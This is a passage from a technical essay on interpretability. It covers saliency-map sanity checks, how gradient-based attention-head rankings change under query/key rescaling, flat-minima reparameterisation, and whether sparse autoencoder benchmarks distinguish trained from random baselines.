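| GradCAM, a coarse map from the last convolutional layer | changes | changes |
| Guided backpropagation | hardly changes | changes, but still highlights the digit |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | signs change, outline remains | signs change, outline remains |

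Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradients and GradCAM pass, while guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM fail. The maps from guided backpropagation also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

The input itself explains the mixed result for gradient times input. Suppose 80% of an image is black, the remaining pixels are equally bright, and we multiply the image by two unrelated random gradients. Both products are zero on the same 80% of pixels. Their rank correlation is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2²/3) = 0.98 if we ignore signs, but 0 on average if we keep them. A high correlation between unsigned maps may therefore reflect only the image, so a control should multiply the same image by random gradients.

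Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome of a sanity check also depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. An untrained network may also respond to the digit because nothing else is there. In that case, similar maps for the two networks would not show that the method's output does not depend on the network.

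They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of an untrained network:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which images were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape.
- They placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the one from a chosen group of five classes.

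In all three, the maps from guided backpropagation differed between trained and untrained networks. In the second and third, they highlighted the relevant object, as plain gradients did.

These examples disprove the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They do not show that its maps are reliable on ordinary photographs, where randomising the weights still left the maps almost unchanged. The evidence is also mostly example maps, which Adebayo and colleagues had shown can mislead. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods pass their version.

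The weight test can reject a method that ignores the weights, but passing it is only weak evidence that a map is correct. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier, found low similarity between the maps before and after randomizing the weights, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would also pass.

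### Ranking attention heads by their gradients

Importance scores for parts of a network often use gradients with respect to the weights. People commonly assume that attention heads with larger gradients matter more to the output, and that engineers can therefore shrink a model by removing heads with small gradients. Kim tested this assumption by multiplying the query weights by a constant and dividing the key weights by the same constant, which leaves every output unchanged.

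Suppose an attention head has one query weight of 2 and one key weight of 3. The output depends only on their product, 6, and the loss rises by 0.1 for each unit increase in the product. The gradient is then 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for the query weight and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the key weight. Multiplying the query weight by 10 and dividing the key weight by 10 keeps the product at 6, but changes the gradients to 0.03 and 2. In general, scaling the query weights by c and the key weights by 1/c multiplies the query gradients by 1/c and the key gradients by c.

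A head's score is the combined length of its two gradients. If these have lengths q and k before the rewrite, the score afterwards is

S(c) = √(q²/c² + k²c²)

The lowest possible score is √(2qk), and there is no upper limit. For example, a head with gradients of length 3 and 4 has a score of 5. A second head with gradients of length 1 and 1 has a score of 1.41, but scaling it by c = 6 raises its score to 6.0 and ranks it above the first head.

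Kim proves that such rewrites can produce *any* ranking of the heads. The argument needs only the formula for S(c):

1. Work out the lowest score that each head can have.
2. Choose a different target score for each head, in the desired order and all above the largest of these minimum scores.
3. For each head, increase c until its score reaches the target. This always works because the score grows continuously and without limit.

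The theorem assumes that neither gradient is zero and that each head has its own scaling factor. When several query heads share a key head, the theorem applies to each group of heads instead of each individual head.

The theorem establishes what is possible, so Kim also measured the typical effect of rescaling. In 66 tests on layers of language classifiers, the three heads with the largest gradients before rescaling and the three with the largest after it had a median of one head in common (an overlap of 1/3). This is no better than chance in a layer with 12 heads, where two random sets of three also have a median of one in common. The overlap was again 1/3 in an image classifier and two sizes of GPT-2.

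In 324 tests on one classifier, the average overlap fell from 0.787 with mild rescaling to 0.512 with the most aggressive. The imbalances Kim found in public checkpoints are milder than these rescalings, so the figures do not measure how much rankings vary between checkpoints as published.

To see whether the rankings affect decisions, Kim removed heads from both versions of each classifier by the same rule and compared the results. Agreement in the table is the number of heads removed from both versions divided by the number removed from at least one.

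| Heads removed | Median agreement | Largest difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three lowest-ranked in one layer | 0.20 | 1.47 points |
| Three highest-ranked in one layer | 0.20 | 10.05 points |
| Lowest-ranked 15% of the whole network | 0.517 | 43.92 points |
| Highest-ranked 15% of the whole network | 0.294 | 27.18 points |

The 43.92-point difference comes from ELECTRA, a language model trained here to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The original and rescaled versions made identical predictions before pruning. The rule then removed 22 heads from each, 18 of which were the same in both. The original's accuracy fell to 50.92%, about chance level, while the rescaled version's was 94.84%.

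The rescaling did not cause the damage, because it was the version with the original weights that failed. The ranking did not reliably indicate that some of its low-scoring heads were essential. The agreement of 18/26 = 0.69 was the highest among the tests of this rule, so a small disagreement about heads can matter more than a large one. ELECTRA is the most extreme of 14 tests on whole networks. With mild rescaling, differences reached about 18 points on two other tasks but stayed below one point for sentiment.

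The same problem affects *gradient clipping*, which private training methods use to limit the influence of any one example. Rescaling changed the clipping decision for a median of 20.8% of examples and a maximum of 50%. Kim had set the threshold at the original median, so half of the examples started above it. A general increase in gradient length could therefore change up to 50% of decisions, even if the order of the examples stayed the same.

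### Scores that survive the rescaling

Kim tested three remedies, all of which selected the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 tests:

- Remove each head in turn and measure the effect on the output. This uses only the function, but requires a separate run for each head.
- Multiply the length of each block of weights by the length of its gradient. Rescaling multiplies one by c and the other by 1/c, so the product does not change.
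- Balance the network first, by rescaling each pair of weight matrices until they have equal length, and then compute the gradients.

The algebra already guaranteed this agreement, so it confirms only that the code works.

Rewriting the network also leaves several established scores unchanged. One is the derivative with respect to a multiplier on a head's output, and another multiplies activations by their gradients. Kim notes that well-known pruning methods use such scores, so they do not share the failure of raw gradient lengths. Saliency maps based on input gradients are also unchanged, because the rewritten network is the same function of its input.

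Balancing lengths is not enough for LoRA, an efficient method for fine-tuning large models. LoRA adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, and replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves the product unchanged for every invertible G. This replacement can mix the columns of B as well as rescale them. Kim therefore measures the gradient with respect to the product itself, restricted to changes that keep its rank. This gives one score for the whole update but none for the individual columns, because a different G changes the columns without changing the product.

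### The precedent of flat minima

Dinh and colleagues had used the same kind of rescaling in 2017 to challenge a popular explanation of why neural networks *generalise*, or work well on new data. In this explanation, which goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, training finds *flat minima*, settings of the weights around which the error hardly rises. Sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the error a lot, should generalise worse.

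Researchers often measure sharpness by the largest curvature of the error, computed from its second derivatives. For a network θ₂ × ReLU(θ₁x) that should output 1 at x = 1, the squared error is (θ₁θ₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and no error, but the largest curvature, 2(θ₁² + θ₂²), is 4 for the first pair and about 200 for the second. Both networks generalise identically, so curvature alone cannot determine how well a network generalises.

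Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with nonzero curvature in a ReLU network has equivalent versions that are arbitrarily sharp. Another measure, the volume of the low-error region around a minimum, can't be used to compare minima because rescaling extends the region without limit, making the volume infinite for every minimum.

The proof is consistent with the observation that, among minima found by ordinary training, flatter ones tend to generalise better. It shows that explaining this observation requires either a flatness measure that has the same value for equivalent networks or a reason to prefer particular coordinates. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed such a measure.

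Later work has not found a simple link between flatness and generalisation. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks. In some settings flatness provably implies generalisation, but in others some of the flattest networks do not generalise. Algorithms that seek flat minima still succeed in some of the latter settings, though not all, so flatness cannot fully explain their success. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found both sharp and flat models that generalised perfectly on artificial tasks.

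### Should symmetries define interpretability?

Implementation invariance is a requirement for attribution methods. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, go further and define an interpretable *model* by four symmetries:

- A user can predict the model's outputs. Translating an input into the user's terms and predicting from there must give the same result as running the model and translating its output.
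- The model keeps only the information that its task requires.
- Its concepts mean the same to the model as to the user.
- It belongs to a class of models that the user can reason about, such as linear ones.

Such a definition has the advantage of being testable. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) derives three related symmetries, one of which is a predicted null. If a model calls an object an apple because it is small and round, changing the background must not change the output. Unlike CKA's invariance to rotation, these symmetries depend on the user, so a person with other concepts or more time to reason would require different ones.

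The first symmetry depends only on a network's inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function either both satisfy it or both violate it. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call it "essential (but not enough)" because a user might predict a model's outputs correctly without understanding how it works inside.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about circuits and mechanisms are causal claims about *how* a system computes its output, not only about what it computes. Evidence for these claims comes from interventions such as switching off a neuron, and the available interventions determine which explanations we can tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

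The networks f and g give the same output for every input, but editing one neuron can distinguish them. At the input (0, 0), both output 0. If we add 1 to the hidden neuron that reads x₁, f still outputs ReLU(1 − 1 − 0) = 0, but g outputs ReLU(1 − 0) = 1. Someone who wants to know which inputs matter should therefore treat f and g alike, but someone who wants to predict the effect of editing a neuron should distinguish between them.

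Kim recounts a similar dispute over attention. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention patterns could leave a model's predictions almost unchanged, and concluded that attention is not an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what we require of one.

The view that mechanisms matter does not justify Kim's raw gradient scores. After a head's queries and keys are rescaled, every edit to the original queries is exactly equivalent to the same edit multiplied by c in the new version. The two versions have the same mechanism in different units. Edits to f and g cannot be matched this way, because the neuron ReLU(x₁) has different values at x₁ = 0.3 and x₁ = 0.6, while ReLU(x₁ − 1) is 0 at both. A claim about a mechanism should therefore still hold after units are changed or neurons are reordered, but it need not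 hold for every network with the same outputs.

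## Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Saliency maps and importance scores describe predefined units, such as pixels, neurons or attention heads. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its own units, the directions in its dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction represents a concept the network has learned, but they have no list of a real network's concepts to check against. They therefore rely on indirect scores, and a random baseline can show how much of a score comes from something other than learned concepts.

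### Rotating the activations

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector x into a list z of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Each entry of z is a *latent*. Row j of E and entry j of b determine when latent j is active, and column j of D is the direction that it adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the average over all inputs of

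‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second favours few active latents. Training usually also keeps the columns of D at length 1. Otherwise it could reduce the penalty just by shrinking z and lengthening the columns.

If we rotate every activation vector from x to Qx, we can replace E with EQᵀ, D with QD and c with Qc, and leave b alone. The encoder then computes EQᵀQx + b = Ex + b, so every latent keeps its value. The reconstruction becomes QDz + Qc = Qx̂, which is as far from Qx as x̂ is from x. Both terms of the loss are therefore unchanged, and the columns of D keep their length. Every SAE for the original activations has an equally good counterpart for the rotated ones, with the same features active on the same inputs.

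The argument also covers the newer TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, because they depend on x only through Ex + b. TopK keeps only the k largest entries of Ex + b, BatchTopK applies that limit to a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

Plain gradient descent preserves this correspondence. For each input, the gradient for row j of E is a scalar times x, and the gradient for column j of D is a scalar times the error x̂ − x. Rotating the data rotates these vectors but does not change the scalars. So if the second SAE starts as a rotated copy of the first, it remains one after the first step and, by induction, after every later step. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) describes this induction for networks with a fully connected first layer.

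If we rotate the starting weights along with the data and use the same batches, the two SAEs should have the same features up to rounding error. If we instead draw new starting weights from a distribution that favours no direction, the predicted null is statistical, and the features should agree as well as those of two SAEs trained on the original data with different random seeds.

That agreement can be low. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. For such an SAE, an overlap of 30% after a rotation would pass. An analyst who expected 100% would report a failure that the rotation didn't cause.

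Several common choices could make the test fail even though the algebra is right:

- **The Adam optimiser** is not equivariant to rotation.
- **Standardising each coordinate** before training depends on the axes. Dividing all coordinates by one common number does not.
- **Starting weights drawn uniformly from an interval** slightly favour some directions over others, unlike Gaussian weights.

Language models have axis structure that such choices could pick up. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compared pairs of Pythia models that differed in random seed and data order. The models' coordinates matched better in the original axes than after a random rotation. This advantage was close to zero before training and grew most after about 30,000 training steps. The result counts against McCann's conclusion that the axes of separately trained Pythia models differ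 by an essentially random rotation.

Nobody seems to have published the full test, which would retrain an SAE on rotated activations. In the closest experiment, McCann moved a trained SAE between separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. Applied directly, the SAE reconstructed the second model's activations worse than a constant vector would. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, the share of variance it explained was within 0.025 of the share it explained on the original model. This confirms that an SAE works in rotated coordinates if one corrects for the rotation, but it does not test whether training would find the same features there.

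One of McCann's other results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Without any correction, 98% of the decoder directions in the two models' SAEs had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best match was above 0.9. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a randomly rotated direction among 16,000 others would have a cosine below 0.2. Both SAEs may have started from the same random decoder and stayed near it, which would explain the high cosines. Rerunning the experiment with different SAE seeds could test this.

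Even a perfect result on the rotation test would not show that an SAE has learned anything, because an SAE with random weights is also equivariant. Testing for learning requires a different control.

### SAEs on transformers with random weights

One such control randomises the network and leaves the SAE's training alone, much as Adebayo and colleagues randomised weights to test saliency maps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

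- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with all weights replaced by Gaussian noise, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings and output weights kept;
- the model as it was at step 0, before any training;
- the trained model with new random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word enters as a different vector each time.

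An automated method scored 100 latents per SAE. A language model reads texts that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. It then receives texts with some tokens marked and judges, using only the description, whether the marked tokens activate the latent.

Trained and randomised versions of the bigger models had largely overlapping scores, but the randomised versions of the smallest model scored noticeably lower. Reconstruction measures were also similar between trained and randomised models. The version with inconsistent embeddings scored near chance, so the method does not give a high score to just any description of any latent.

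That last version suggests that the high scores come from latents that respond to single tokens. As with probes on untrained networks, each token still has its own vector, so a latent can respond to the token "dog" and nothing else. The description "the word dog" is then correct and predicts the latent's activity well. The score accurately measures the quality of the description, but the latent reflects the input text rather than anything the network learned.

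Heap and colleagues also show that random weights can preserve sparse structure. If the input is a sparse sum x = Fs, where the columns of F are directions and most entries of s are zero, a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WF)s. The directions change, but the sparse coefficients stay the same, so an SAE can still look for them. In toy experiments, the outputs of small random ReLU networks were even easier to reconstruct sparsely than the inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or increasing sparsity is the dominant effect in transformers.

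One measure did separate trained from random networks. It is the entropy of the distribution obtained by summing a latent's activation on each distinct token in its top examples. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

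Entropy cannot replace the interpretability score, because the version with inconsistent embeddings had high entropy throughout. Its latents responded to many tokens without any pattern. A latent that is easy to describe and responds to many tokens is better evidence of learning than one that meets only one of these conditions.

The scores do not always overlap. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers in 2023, and that SAEs on chess-playing transformers extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They also state that their own result does not imply that SAEs on trained models fail to find learned features.

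### Recovering features when the answer is known

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the SAEs themselves, first on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched how the data was made. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine of at least about 0.8 with it.

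| Setting | Architecture | Variance explained | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features equally frequent | TopK | – | 99.9% |
| | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 67% | almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) |
| Frequencies vary widely | TopK | about 71% | 43% |
| | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 71% | 7–9% |

A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. In the second setting, the probability that a feature was active ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, and almost all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent.

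The figure of 7–9% sounds worse than it is, because the features found are the most frequent ones. Under the frequency distribution that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that found only the top 8% could therefore be expected to explain a large share of the variance. The simpler setting, where all features are equally frequent, is stronger evidence against using reconstruction as a test. In that setting, three architectures explained two thirds of the variance while finding almost none of the true directions.

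How often this happens outside such data is less clear. TopK's advantage did not carry over to a real language model, where its frozen baselines were again competitive. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike features in text.

### Freezing half of the SAE

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They compared each with three baselines trained on the same 500 million tokens:

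- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, so a random projection determines what each latent responds to. Only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.
- **Softly frozen decoder.** The decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder learns freely.

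The baselines scored 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Sparse probing predicts a concept, such as a text's language, from one or a few latents. Causal editing uses the RAVEL benchmark, which replaces the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

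No single baseline achieves all three results. The interpretability and editing scores come from the softly frozen decoder, and the probing score comes from a fully frozen one. The table shows the BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 active latents per input.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
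| Softly frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Softly frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | – | 0.712 |
| Softly frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | – | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, all directions equally likely | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, drawn from the activations' covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
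| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

### Why the softly frozen decoder can still learn

A latent whose direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction has turned by 37 degrees. At length 1, it has a component of 0.8 along the starting direction and a component of 0.6 that can point in any direction at right angles to it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have an absolute cosine of about 0.02, so training can raise a latent's cosine with a true feature from 0.02 to about 0.6. If five latents with unrelated starting directions all turn this far towards the same feature, their sum has a cosine of 0.86 with it.

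Korznikov and colleagues argue that the baseline is very unlikely to find real features. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given feature lies within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions. This rules out an exact match, but a latent can respond to the right inputs or push the activations in a useful direction without one.

Their results also suggest that it matters how far the decoder can move. A decoder that can turn by at most 18 degrees (a cosine of 0.95) has a higher explained variance than a fully frozen one (0.691 against 0.430) and a higher editing score (0.681 against 0.562). They chose the cosine limit of 0.8 after noticing that ordinary SAEs also stay close to their starting directions early in training, when reconstruction has almost levelled off. The softly frozen decoder is therefore better described as an SAE with restricted learning than as a random one.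 Its success shows that good scores do not require decoder directions that match features exactly.

### Which half does each score depend on?

The fully frozen decoder poses a different problem because the encoder in this baseline was trained on 500 million tokens. Sparse probing and automated interpretability use only the latents' activations, which the encoder computes, so the baseline's high probing score does not come from a random encoder.

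Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, demonstrated this dependence directly. He took a published SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder directions among the latents, leaving the encoder unchanged. He also built an SAE in which both halves were random, with a threshold that gave it the same average number of active latents. He then ran six tests from SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE benchmarks:

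| Test | Published SAE | Decoder shuffled | Both halves random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger set of tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

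The first three scores are invariant to any change in the decoder, so they cannot show that its directions are meaningful. Even if a latent is easy to describe, someone who wants to steer a model by adding the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations needs evidence from editing those activations.

A frozen encoder is the appropriate baseline for those three scores, and it did worse than the headline figures suggest. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, and its probing accuracy with one latent was 0.638, compared with 0.721 for the trained autoencoder. Its accuracy was still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results partly to the size of the dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a concept by chance.

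How closely the best random direction matches a concept should also depend on the effective number of dimensions. If the activations varied equally across 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09 with a given concept direction. If the activations varied mainly in 50 dimensions, the best cosine would be about 0.55.

An edit that does nothing can score about 0.5 on editing, because the score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same. In one Llama run, a baseline collapsed completely, explaining no variance and scoring exactly 0.500 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On layer 19 of Gemma, trained SAEs scored about 0.51 and the baselines at least 0.49. These two layers therefore provide little evidence about whether learned features help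 with editing. On layer 12, where scores spread more widely, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above the do-nothing level, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoders about 0.06.

### What the scores can certify

Trained SAEs beat Chanin's fully random SAE on all six tests. This is compatible with the results of Korznikov and colleagues, because Chanin's random SAE learned only a threshold, while each of their frozen baselines trained at least one half. Together, the results show that training improves the scores and that much of the improvement does not require both halves to learn freely.

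Across the three layers, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the frozen baselines in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the other 19 results are weak evidence of equality. Chanin estimates that two single runs of the standard one-latent probing test must differ by 0.035 before the difference is reliable, which is more than the headline gap of 0.03.

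One objection to the frozen baselines is that latents may carry meaning in groups instead of individually. Korznikov and colleagues reply that SAEs are useful mainly because people label and edit single latents. They add that the best baselines also came within 3% to 8% of trained SAEs on probing with five latents. That gap can still mean substantially more errors. For BatchTopK on layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAE was wrong 10% of the time and the best baseline 17%.

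They describe their findings as "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs", and the evidence supports that narrower claim. If a score is nearly as high when half of an SAE is random, the score alone does not show that the SAE has found the network's features. The trained SAE may still have found some of them.

They propose training all three baselines alongside any new SAE, with the same data and settings, and reporting the gap for each score separately. A large gap would be evidence that the learned part matters for that score.

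A metric can be unreliable even if a random SAE scores badly on it. Spurious correlation removal measures how well deleting a few latents makes a biased classifier ignore a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to predict profession. The random SAE failed this test completely, but Chanin found that on artificial data with known features, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether deleting latents for one class leaves other classes alone, had almost no correlation with true feature recovery at its standard setting.

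Sparse probing did much better in the same experiment. For concepts built from features that the SAEs could represent, its rank correlation with true recovery was between 0.48 and 0.87. It can therefore help to compare SAEs, even though a high score doesn't show that a particular SAE recovered the true features. Its accuracy also saturates early. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored over 99% on single features, although the average cosine between learned and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

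Newer evaluations test more than how well a latent can be described. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active when the text is paraphrased. In TopK SAEs on GPT-2, this share fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare latents as the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 entries and the number of active latents increased with it. In a separate experiment, they varied the two factors independently and traced the decline to the number of active latents. Allowing more active latents improved reconstruction but made rare latents less stable.

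A paraphrase test could help separate latents for meanings from the single-word latents that a random transformer also produces. The test would need its own random baseline, matched for how often each latent is active. A latent unrelated to the text would stay active on 60% of paraphrases by chance if it were active on 60% of inputs, but on only 2% if it were active on 2%. Rarely active latents in GPT-2 stay active far more often than chance, but latents from an autoencoder with a frozen random encoder might too, because paraphrases often share words and have similar activations.
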